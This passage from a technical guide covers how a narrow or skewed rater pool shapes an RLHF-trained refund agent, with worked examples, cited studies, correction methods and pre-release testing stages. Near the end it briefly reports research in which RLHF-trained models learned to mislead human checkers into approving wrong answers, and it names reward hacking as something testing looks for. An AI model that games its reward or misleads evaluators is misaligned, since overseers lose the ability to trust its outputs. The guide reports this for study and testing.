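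| Trainer and generator disagree about fresh tokens | Altered tokens, a template error or differences between the two programs | Compare one attempt token by token, then mask what still disagrees |
| The disagreement grows with an attempt's age | Stale data | Lower the age limit and turn on the ratio correction |
| Zeros cluster on one machine or at one time | Infrastructure failures | Remove those attempts before computing advantages, and replace them |
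| Malformed tool calls increase | A judge that forgives them | End the attempt at the first malformed call with a reward of zero |

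## How a narrow rater pool shapes the trained agent

A training run without any of these symptoms can still produce an agent that suits its raters better than its customers. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so a high reward is not evidence that the agent does what anyone else wants.

### Missing, outvoted and uninformed raters

Suppose the refund agent has received the photo of the cracked kettle. It can refund the original card immediately or first ask whether the customer still uses that card. The shop's rules allow both, so the agent's choice depends on which one the raters preferred.

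A group is missing if none of its members rated anything. Customers who pay with prepaid cards, for example, may throw the card away once it is empty. If every rater has an ordinary bank card, the votes contain no information about this problem, so no statistical test on them can uncover it. The reward model still scores conversations with prepaid customers, but it extrapolates from what raters with bank cards liked.

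A group is outvoted when its members rate but other raters outnumber them. Recruiting the group in proportion to its size does not prevent this, because a group that makes up a minority of customers will also make up a minority of raters.

Raters are uninformed if they would choose differently once they knew what the affected customer knows. A contractor comparing two messages may not know that a refund to a discarded card can take weeks to trace. The whole pool might then prefer the faster message, and hiring more such contractors would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Coyne allows an exception for questions about what a community thinks, which raters from outside the community can answer if they are good at detecting its views, as experienced support staff may be with customers.

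### Seventy raters against thirty

Let 70% of raters want the agent to pay at once and 30% want it to ask first. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the RLHF objective does with such a gap. If a share *p* of raters prefers action A to action B, the best policy satisfies:

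$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β is 1 and the reference model chooses each action half the time, the agent pays at once in 70% of cases, the same as the share of raters who prefer that action. But Slocum and colleagues say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds of paying at once to the 10th power or higher.

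| Raters who want payment at once | Agent pays at once, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 12% | Almost never |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Almost always |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | Almost always |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost always |

Suppose that only 45% of the shop's customers want payment at once. This could happen if 36% of customers use prepaid cards and all want the agent to ask first, while the other 64% split 70 to 30 like the raters. With β at 0.1, a pool that matched the customers would produce an agent that asks first 88% of the time. The actual pool produces one that almost never asks, even though 55% of customers want it to.

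The make-up of the pool matters most when opinion is nearly even. Going from 70% to 80% changes the agent's behaviour by 0.02 percentage points, while going from 45% to 55% changes it by 76 points. GRPO's usual normalisation can make even a tiny majority count as much as a large one. If the attempts in a group differ only in whether the agent pays or asks, a 51 to 49 split among raters gives the same advantages as an 80 to 20 split.

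### When the minority has more at stake

Votes also leave out how much each person cares. Suppose paying at once is worth +1 to each member of the 70% majority, who is spared a message, and −5 to each member of the 30% minority, who has to chase a lost refund. The average value of paying at once is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. Asking first has a value of 0, so it is better on average, but paying at once still wins by 70 votes to 30.

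*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer to read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

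These calculations assume that every rater has a fixed preference and never makes mistakes, that the reward model fits the votes exactly, and that training reaches the best policy. A real run usually stops before reaching the best policy, so its results will be less extreme. The effect of noisy labels depends on where the noise comes from.

If every rater picks the wrong button 10% of the time, the split becomes 66 to 34, and with β at 0.1 the agent still pays at once in 99.9% of cases. But people may err less when they care more. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own stakes. Majority raters, with +1 at stake, choose paying at once 73% of the time, and minority raters, with −5 at stake, choose it 0.7% of the time. Paying at once then gets 51.4% of the votes, and the agent does it 63% of the time. If the raters were noisier, so that every stake counted half as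 much, asking first would win with 54% of the votes.

Noise of this second kind helps because it makes vote shares depend on how strongly people prefer an option. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much it helps. They assign each option a value from 0 to 1 for each user and use a number, *k*, to measure how decisively people choose. They prove what share of the best possible average value each method achieves in the worst case, given unlimited comparisons and no KL limit.

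| *k* | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | RLHF guarantees at least | Most that any method can guarantee with one comparison per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 85% | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 16% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4% | 20% |

These figures are for the least favourable population, and results for an ordinary one may be far better. With a KL limit, RLHF's worst case gets exponentially worse as *k* grows. In the example Gölz and colleagues construct, most comparisons involve an option the policy can hardly ever produce, so the reward model is inaccurate about the two options the policy does choose between. This is a reason to collect comparisons between actions the current policy takes, although the paper does not establish how much that would help.

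### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. This most obviously includes the rater's identity, but also the criterion the rater had in mind and even the day of the week.

They prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all options, and a reward model that can give each option any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule.

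Borda count is the same as majority vote when there are two options, but with three the majority's favourite can lose, as in an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairings, red gets seven votes, blue six and green two, so red wins. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would beat red by three to two. The attempts a team includes in its comparisons can therefore matter as much as the raters.

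Borda count does not always favour the majority's first choice. It can instead favour a broadly acceptable option such as red, which is everybody's first or second choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this partly explains why trained models can seem like a "safe average".

Raters can also benefit from lying under this rule. If the three people who like blue falsely rank red last, blue wins with six votes to green's five and red's four. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but a shop that rates an agent it also buys might have one.

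A better fitting method cannot fully solve the intensity problem. Raters who always choose the option they prefer cast the same votes whether the minority stands to lose 5 or 1, yet the average value of paying at once is −0.8 if the loss is 5 and +0.4 if it is 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons alone, however many are collected, cannot always identify the option with the highest average value.

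They first tested the theory on artificial data, in which each option was a number from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth that number to everyone. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the rest. The learned scores closely followed Borda count, which ranks options by the share of comparisons they win. An option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons, while the option at 1 wins only about 55%, even though it has the highest average value.

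The second test used HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The researchers then tested each reward model on pairs of replies to prompts designed to extract harmful answers.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

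The model trained on both sets fell between the other two and was not safe enough for anyone who cared about harm. The hidden context here was the raters' instruction, not their group, but raters who interpreted one instruction in two ways would produce the same mixture.

According to Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a later reply by Xiao and others (2025) proves that RLHF does respect head-to-head majorities if only one person labels each comparison, as was the case for most of InstructGPT's data. Under that condition RLHF avoids the colour paradox, but the result does not help an outvoted minority.

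### One reward for groups that disagree

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. Fitting one model to everybody's votes recovers the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many labels each group supplied. The distance between the fitted parameters φ* and those that would suit group *u* is then at least:

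$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here η is the group's share of the labels, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* is a limit on the size of the model's features. In the refund case, the bound is proportional to 0.7 for the minority and 0.3 for the majority. A second theorem shows that the loss carries over to the trained policy.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem, which shows that one reward cannot be ideal for every group. That is unsurprising when one group wants what another rejects. The theorem doesn't show that the minority must do as badly as it does under RLHF, and the paper's first experiment suggests otherwise. There, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. With RLHF, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Another training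 method in the same paper produced reviews that were both positive and short, so the two groups' preferences were compatible.

The larger experiment trained Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The researchers varied the ratio between two groups of simulated users, then measured how well the reward model predicted each group's choices and how often the trained model did better than the original by each group's standard.

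| Majority to minority | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56% | 52% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 58% | 44% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55% | 48% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55% | 45% |

Most of the drop in accuracy occurred when the ratio of majority to minority raters rose from 1:1 to 2:1. At 2:1, when the minority made up a third of the raters, the reward model already predicted its choices no better than chance. At 10:1 the minority's win rate was below 50%, meaning that training had made the model worse for that group. Each win rate is based on only 50 prompts and has a margin of error of about 14 points, but two other pairs of groups gave similar results at 10:1, with win rates of 46% and 45%.

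A single reward can also fail when no group is in the majority. Suppose a third of raters rank paying at once first, asking second and handing the case to a colleague third. Another third prefer asking, then handing over, then paying. The last third prefer handing over, then paying, then asking. Paying then beats asking, asking beats handing over, and handing over beats paying, each by two votes to one. Dong and colleagues show why no set of scores can reproduce this. Each result requires a gap of ln 2 between the two scores, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three actions the same score, as it would if the raters had no preferences.

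More raters or a larger reward model won't necessarily help. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, with general preferences, at least one such circle of preferences becomes almost certain as the rater pool grows. They also show that a reward model uncovers more circles when it distinguishes more finely between replies. In their experiments on three preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at a medium level of detail.

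Feedback from real groups produced far smaller differences than feedback from Chakraborty's simulated groups, which differed by design. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports on chat models fine-tuned on feedback from different demographic groups. Emotional-awareness scores were slightly higher with feedback from liberal raters than from conservative ones (by 0.049), and with feedback from White raters than from Black raters (by 0.046). Toxicity was slightly lower with feedback from women than from men (by 0.035). Training on emotional awareness had no measurable effect on toxicity, or vice versa.

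Small average differences can still hide a poor fit for one group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model can replace human annotators, in this case for judging the safety of conversations. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A team that uses a model as its judge could miss such a failure by checking only the overall agreement.

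### Preference collapse

A policy can misrepresent raters' preferences even when it is trained with a reward model that represents them perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. One cause is that β, the weight on the KL penalty, is usually small. The other is the reference model, because the KL penalty passes its biases on to the policy.

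With the same 70 to 30 split and β at 1, if the reference model pays at once 99% of the time, the trained agent does so 99.6% of the time. If the reference model pays at once only 1% of the time, the trained agent does so just 2.3% of the time, even though most raters prefer it. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that 2.3% to 98%. The trained agent therefore keeps the reference model's bias when the penalty is strong and amplifies the raters' majority preference when it is weak.

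Such lopsided reference models are common. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that answer length causes this, since each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. After standard RLHF, the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's was 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for OPT, where 0 would be a perfect match. A modified penalty lowered these figures to 1.57 and 0.68. The comparison is with the reward model, so it doesn't show how far either policy was from people's preferences.

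Whether a policy should match the raters' proportions is debatable. Slocum and colleagues give the example of asking how best to reduce income inequality, where 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage. An assistant that gives this answer 99% of the time hides the other views. A refund agent is different because each customer gets one action. If 70% of customers prefer an immediate refund and 30% do not, an agent that always refunds immediately suits 70% of them. An agent that does so in a random 70% of cases suits only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

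As Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, favouring the majority also helps when raters disagree only because some have made mistakes, since individual mistakes cancel out as they would in a vote. For the refund agent, collapse is therefore harmful mainly when the pool has the wrong majority, when the minority has much more to lose, or when the agent could have told the two kinds of customer apart.

### When a narrow pool does little harm

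Almost everyone agrees on some criteria. If 85% of raters and 95% of customers want the agent to apologise for a broken kettle, it will learn to apologise whichever group rates it. LMArena's visitors and the expert raters who checked their judgments also picked the same winner, but they disagreed about the margin.

On questions of fact, raters' knowledge matters more than their variety. If five electrical engineers each judge a kettle's safety correctly 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. This gain over a single engineer disappears if they all learned the same mistake.

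A narrow pool is also adequate when the agent serves the people who rated it. A tool that sorts tickets for 40 support staff can learn from their ratings. However, a tool that drafts their replies also affects the customers who read them, so its target population includes those customers as well as the staff.

Even a varied pool with hidden context can give the right ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks options by average value if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Differences in taste over two polite phrasings might nearly meet this condition, but differences over immediate payment do not, because it is a small convenience to most customers and a serious problem for a few.

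Losing a vote is not always unfair. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many questions and those who lose on one can win on another. If the refund agent's team stored rater IDs, it can check whether the same people lose on tone, speed and exceptions. If they do, the agent is consistently wrong for them.

### From chat models to agents

The experiments described here used single pieces of text for training or scoring, and Chakraborty's simulated the raters, so applying their results to the refund agent is an inference. The closest evidence from tool users is indirect. Airbnb's reply model lost citation accuracy when it learned from staff preferences alone, which suggests that raters' blind spots can carry over into a working support tool. Neither that project nor the harm-recovery study trained a separate agent on each group's judgements and compared the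 results.

The arithmetic of the 70 to 30 split should hold for a single decision if the rest of the conversation goes equally well after either action. Over a full trajectory, the effect could be weaker or stronger. Code checks stop the worst outcomes whatever the raters prefer, but an agent's mistakes move money, which raises the stakes for an outvoted customer.

Unlike a chatbot giving a one-off answer, an agent can also ask the customer before it acts. One question about the card would reveal which kind of customer it is serving. But 70% of the raters voted against that question, so training on their votes removes the behaviour that could have protected the other 30%.

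## Correcting for a narrow rater pool

If no rater has used a prepaid card, the shop has to find raters who have. Reweighting and newer training methods only work with judgements the team has already collected, so they cannot recover a view that nobody expressed.

### Recruiting the missing people

The team should compare its raters with the agent's users on traits that could change an answer. For the refund agent, payment method matters more than marital status. The shop's order records show how many customers pay with prepaid cards, and abandoned conversations show which customers give up on the current agent.

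How many people to recruit depends on what the team wants to learn. Coyne distinguishes representation, where the pool mirrors the population, from diversity, where it covers a wide range of situations. Representation suits questions about what customers prefer, while diversity suits questions about what could harm them, because people often foresee harms in their own situation that outsiders miss. Five prepaid customers may be enough to alert the shop that refunds can go to discarded cards, but even 50 would leave a 14-point margin of error in estimating the share who want the agent to ask first.

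The new raters should spend their time on the comparisons that the existing data cover worst. In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) study a simplified model in which *d* numbers describe each user's taste. They prove that one comparison chosen where the data are sparsest can be worth up to *d* ordinary ones. In simulations, choosing extra comparisons this way did 57.5% better than choosing them at random. The simulations added data for one target user and did not involve recruiting new raters, so they support the principle only indirectly. For the shop, this principle means showing prepaid customers conversations about where a refund goes and leaving apologies to the existing raters.

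Paying fifty customers 20 dollars an hour to judge 20 pairs each, at five minutes a pair, costs about 1,670 dollars, plus the expense of finding them. The harder problem is that a team cannot recruit for differences it has not thought of. Complaints, failed refunds and open-ended interviews will reveal some of them. Even after recruitment, larger groups can still outvote smaller ones. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that even training designed for diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one.

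### Reweighting the ratings

Suppose a company's internal help agent serves developers and support staff equally, but 800 of its 1,000 raters are developers and 200 support staff. The team can weight each rater by dividing their group's target share by its actual share. Each developer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each support worker 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Training then multiplies the loss on each pair by its rater's weight. If the team also divides each rater's weight by the number of pairs they judged, raters who judged more pairs no longer have more influence.

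Reweighting can reverse what the agent learns. In a hypothetical pool, 60% of developers but 20% of support staff want the agent to close a solved ticket without asking. Developers are 80% of the raters, so the unweighted vote for closing is 52%. Reweighting the two groups equally lowers it to 40%. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that closes tickets without asking half the time, an agent trained on the unweighted votes does so 69% of the time, and one trained on the weighted votes does so 2% of the time.

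The cost is precision. The formula for the effective number of raters, written with weights, gives:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

The 1,000 raters now provide as much information as 640 equally weighted ones, which is tolerable. Weighting up a smaller group loses much more information. If only ten of the shop's 1,000 raters use prepaid cards, raising them to 36% of the total gives each a weight of 36 and cuts the effective number of raters to 75. One careless rater who uses prepaid cards then counts as much as 56 who don't. The team can cap the weights, but this leaves some of the imbalance in place.

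Weighting also assumes that the members of a group who rated are representative of those who didn't. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which weights models of different communities by population share, calls a similar assumption strong and difficult to test. A team can roughly check whether its raters are representative by recruiting more members of the group to judge some of the same pairs.

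### A panel chosen by lottery

Sana and colleagues tested both selection and weighting on PRISM, a chat dataset that records its raters' demographics. They used sortition, the lottery method for filling citizens' assemblies. Their algorithm draws only from panels that meet the quotas, with the odds set to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible. They drew one panel of 145 people, matched to US adults on seven attributes, and trained a model only on its members' preferences. They trained a second model on all the raters, weighting each by their chance of selection.

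They trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO, giving every version 3,538 updates. They tested the models against 75 principles from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 broadly representative US adults had proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, in random order, producing 15,000 rankings. The scores below, for the 8-billion-parameter models, are the average number of rival answers that each model's answer beat, out of four.

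| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the model from PRISM's US subset 57.6% of the time. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The models ranked in the same order at all three model sizes.

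Representativeness may not explain the panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting raters by their chance of selection gives the same objective, on average, as training on panels drawn from the lottery. If representativeness were the main cause, the weighted model should have scored close to the panel's model, but it scored much closer to the unweighted one. The panel's model also made about 20 passes over its small dataset, while the models trained on all raters made two. Retraining it with fewer updates did not change the ranking. However, the researchers did not report a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which would have separated the effect of representativeness from that of a small dataset.

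Even the weighted model's small gain has two possible causes, because its weights also kept raters who gave more ratings from having more influence. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and no humans judged the models' answers. These were chat models, so the gains may not carry over to agents. Still, a balanced panel with a tenth of the data did at least as well as the full pool, so a team with little money can reasonably choose a small, balanced pool over a large, convenient one.

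Sortition requires a team to collect data on traits such as religion and ethnicity and to protect it carefully. Sana and colleagues also acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A shop can instead set quotas on payment method and past complaints, which are less sensitive and more relevant to the decision.

### Modelling the disagreement

A balanced pool still produces a single score for each attempt, which hides whether raters agreed. A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores instead. In the simpler of two versions by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each attempt a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and learns them from ordinary preference pairs through this formula:

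$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the sigmoid. Suppose paying at once has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while asking first has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Under the formula, 55% of raters should prefer paying at once, and a policy trained on the means would learn to pay at once. A cautious team can train on a low quantile instead of the mean. At the 1% quantile, paying at once scores −3.0 and asking first scores −0.2, so the agent learns to ask first.

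The researchers tested this on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF. Their second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each score in a fixed set.

| Reward model | Score used | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
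| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers used the low quantile, so the benefit came from caution about contested replies. Teams can also use the models to check a dataset for hidden disagreement by calculating *r*², the share of variation in scores that the visible text explains. For the first version, *r*² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels and 0.77 on harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the mixture. A low value indicates that something missing from the data is affecting the choices, but does not identify the cause.

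Preference pairs alone do not determine the spread of rewards, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse quality labels for individual responses. Collecting several votes on some pairs also helps. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trains on every annotator's label and argues that predicting disagreement with a model costs less than collecting several labels for every pair.

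A mean and spread also describe raters' scores badly when the raters split into two opposed camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that raters who disagree often fall into clusters or opposite poles, and it uses a model that can predict a distribution of scores with several peaks. The model predicted several peaks more often where people disagreed more strongly.

The low quantile can give a small or careless minority of raters a veto. A team can instead choose a less extreme quantile, such as 10%, or leave the reward unchanged and have people review the most contested attempts. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend inspecting such cases by hand before release.

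### Protecting the worst-off group

When the team can tell groups of raters apart, it can train for the group that the agent serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model to each group and, at each step, improve the policy for the group whose reward is lowest. They call this max-min training. The raters need no group labels, because the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. With two groups of simulated raters, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

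When majority raters outnumbered minority raters ten to one, the minority's win rates were 56% to 60% under max-min training, compared with 45% to 46% under ordinary RLHF. The majority's win rates also rose slightly. These figures come from the same small simulation, in which GPT-4 was also the judge. The minority gained in all three pairs of groups, which is more persuasive than any single figure.

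Comparing groups is harder with real data. A reward model learns only differences between scores, so the team can't tell which group has the lowest reward until it puts the groups' scores on a common scale with a common zero. The team could set each group's zero at the starting agent's average score, but choosing the scale is still a value judgement.

Max-min training can also let a small loss to a minority outweigh a large gain to the majority. If paying at once is worth +1 to 70% of customers and −0.1 to the other 30%, its average value is +0.67, yet the max-min agent asks first. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives more weight to groups with low past scores but still gives some weight to every group. For example, two groups with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 27% and 73%. This method raised the worst group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging, and usually had a higher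 overall average than max-min training.

On questions from a global opinion survey, the method even did better for the worst group than training on that group alone. With the smallest model, however, max-min training had the higher average on one US survey task (0.823 against 0.780). The models had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice opinion questions. Another model predicted each group's preferences. Group rewards are harder to define for a refund agent, which has to produce a whole conversation.

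A team that uses DPO can get similar protection without reward models. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add the group's name to the prompt and raise the weight of any group with a high loss. Their abbreviation for the method, GRPO, is also used for group relative policy optimisation, which is unrelated. Their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. On artificial data with groups of equal size but different preferences, it beat weighting by group size, which has no effect when sizes are equal.

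Ramesh and colleagues found that giving extra weight to groups with high loss has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally easy to learn. A group whose members are evenly split will always have a high loss, and extra weight cannot satisfy both halves, so the team should check agreement within each group before adding weight.

### Following the individual user

A group's name does not reliably describe an individual customer. Some prepaid customers keep their cards, and some people with ordinary accounts have just closed them. An agent can ask the customer directly, and training can also account for preferences more finely. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), for example, computes each attempt's advantage relative to its own preference group, so that one group's rewards do not set the baseline for another.

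*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a method that combines clarifying questions with memory. Before acting, the agent searches its notes on the user and asks a question if they don't resolve an ambiguous request. After acting, it accepts corrections and updates its notes. The refund agent might ask where to send the 40 dollars, remember that the customer chose store credit, and switch to the card when the customer later objects. The model's weights never change, so PAHF is not RLHF even in the loose sense.

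The researchers built two benchmarks with simulated users. In one, a household agent fetched or placed objects for 40 users. In the other, a shopping agent chose among three products, or none, for 20 users. The agents learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, relearned the preferences after they changed, and took a second test. The table gives the percentage of test tasks the agents completed correctly.

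| Method | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory and questions | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (memory and both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Corrections account for most of the gain. In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking. Adding questions to corrections raised test scores by at most 3.4 points but also prevented many mistakes early in learning. This makes questions more valuable than the test scores indicate for an agent that moves money, because a correction made after a refund is issued may come too late.

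Liang and colleagues also show how quickly questions pay off. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes over *T* tasks is at most:

$$K + \gamma\, T\, m^{-k}$$

*K* is the number of times the user's preferences change, γ is the share of tasks that are ambiguous, and *k* is the number of questions per ambiguous task. Each question has *m* equally informative answers. With 1,000 tasks, a fifth of them ambiguous, and four possible answers per question, the second term is 200 without questions, 50 with one question and 12.5 with two. The result assumes that users correct the first mistake after each change, but a real customer may leave instead.

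Simulated users never tire of questions, and the researchers gave many of them unusual tastes, which makes memory more useful than it would be for ordinary customers. A shop must also store personal notes securely and let people delete them. Many customers ask for a refund once a year or less, so one question at the right moment will help them more than memory will.

Personalisation can also teach an agent to agree with whatever its user believes. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a reward model causes this failure when it scores a reply higher merely for agreeing with the user. It proposes rewarding an agent for changing its answer only in response to new evidence or argument. Likewise, the refund agent should record in its notes that a customer prefers store credit, but not accept the customer's belief that the shop refunds everything after 60 days.

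### When a choice affects other people

Coyne leaves style largely to the company but argues for wider public input on politically controversial questions. For agents, this suggests a division based on who bears the consequences. An agent should follow its user when the user bears them. When other people do, the user's preference is only one consideration, and the agent needs a limit that the user cannot change.

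| Decision | Who bears the result | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a card or as store credit | The customer | The customer |
| Short or detailed messages | The customer | The customer, within the shop's style |
| Exception on day 31 | The shop, and customers whom it refused earlier | Managers set the limit, and staff judge cases within it |
| Revealing a flatmate's order | The flatmate | The flatmate, under a rule that the user cannot waive |
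| Merging code without running the tests | Colleagues and the software's users | The team that owns the code |

PAHF's benchmarks measure only whether an agent satisfied its own user, so they cannot detect harm to a flatmate or a colleague. A team has to test for that separately.

### Taking the question out of the reward

Some questions should not depend on a vote among raters. For these, the team can write a rule, enforce it in code where possible, and remove the affected comparisons from the preference data so that the reward does not conflict with the rule. If a rule needs interpretation, a model can apply it to the agent's attempts. Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, does this with a list of principles.

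For the kettle refund, the rule could be to ask before refunding to a prepaid card and to refund everyone else at once. In the earlier example, always refunding at once suited 45% of customers and always asking suited 55%. If the order record shows the type of card, this rule suits 81% of customers, including all of the 36% with prepaid cards and 70% of the rest. The shop can change the rule later without retraining the agent.

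That figure is calculated from invented shares. None of the studies of reweighting, max-min training or PAHF compared its method with a written rule, so the case for rules is based only on their low cost and clarity. Rules are also rigid, and they don't help with matters such as tone that nobody can write down precisely.

A more serious worry is that a written policy replaces a narrow pool of raters with an even narrower group of managers. Coyne describes a variation called collective constitutional AI, in which a representative outside body chooses the principles. The 75 principles in the sortition study came from such an exercise. A shop could ask a random sample of customers to propose and vote on refund rules. This would cost less than rating thousands of conversations, and customers could read the resulting rules and object to them. But if managers can overrule the vote, presenting the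 rules as the customers' decision would shift responsibility onto people who never had the final say.

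## Testing the agent before release

Reweighting raters or writing a refund rule doesn't guarantee that the new agent will serve customers better than the old one. A shop can test this in five stages, starting with the tests that take the least effort so that raters don't spend time on an agent that loses refunds.

| Stage | What it tests | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Success on tasks that nobody used in training | The new version completes fewer tasks or breaks a rule the old one kept |
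| New raters | Whether people prefer the new version to the old | Raters prefer the old version |
| User groups | Whether any group is worse off | The results leave serious harm to a group plausible |
| Search for reward hacking | Whether the gains are real | An exploit explains the gains or misleads customers |
| Limited trial | Real customers and real money | Wrong refunds or complaints exceed a preset limit |

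The team should set these limits before it sees any results, because after months of work it will be tempted to excuse a bad one.

### Why the training reward and the original raters are not enough

Training raises the reward whether or not the agent improves, as Baldo and colleagues' counsellor showed. The reward model's accuracy on a public benchmark is no substitute for testing the agent, because it measures only the reward model. The original raters' judgments have the same gaps as the reward model. If none of them thought about discarded prepaid cards, they will approve the same mistake again.

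Even new raters can't replace the verifier. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after RLHF, but correctness barely improved. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%.

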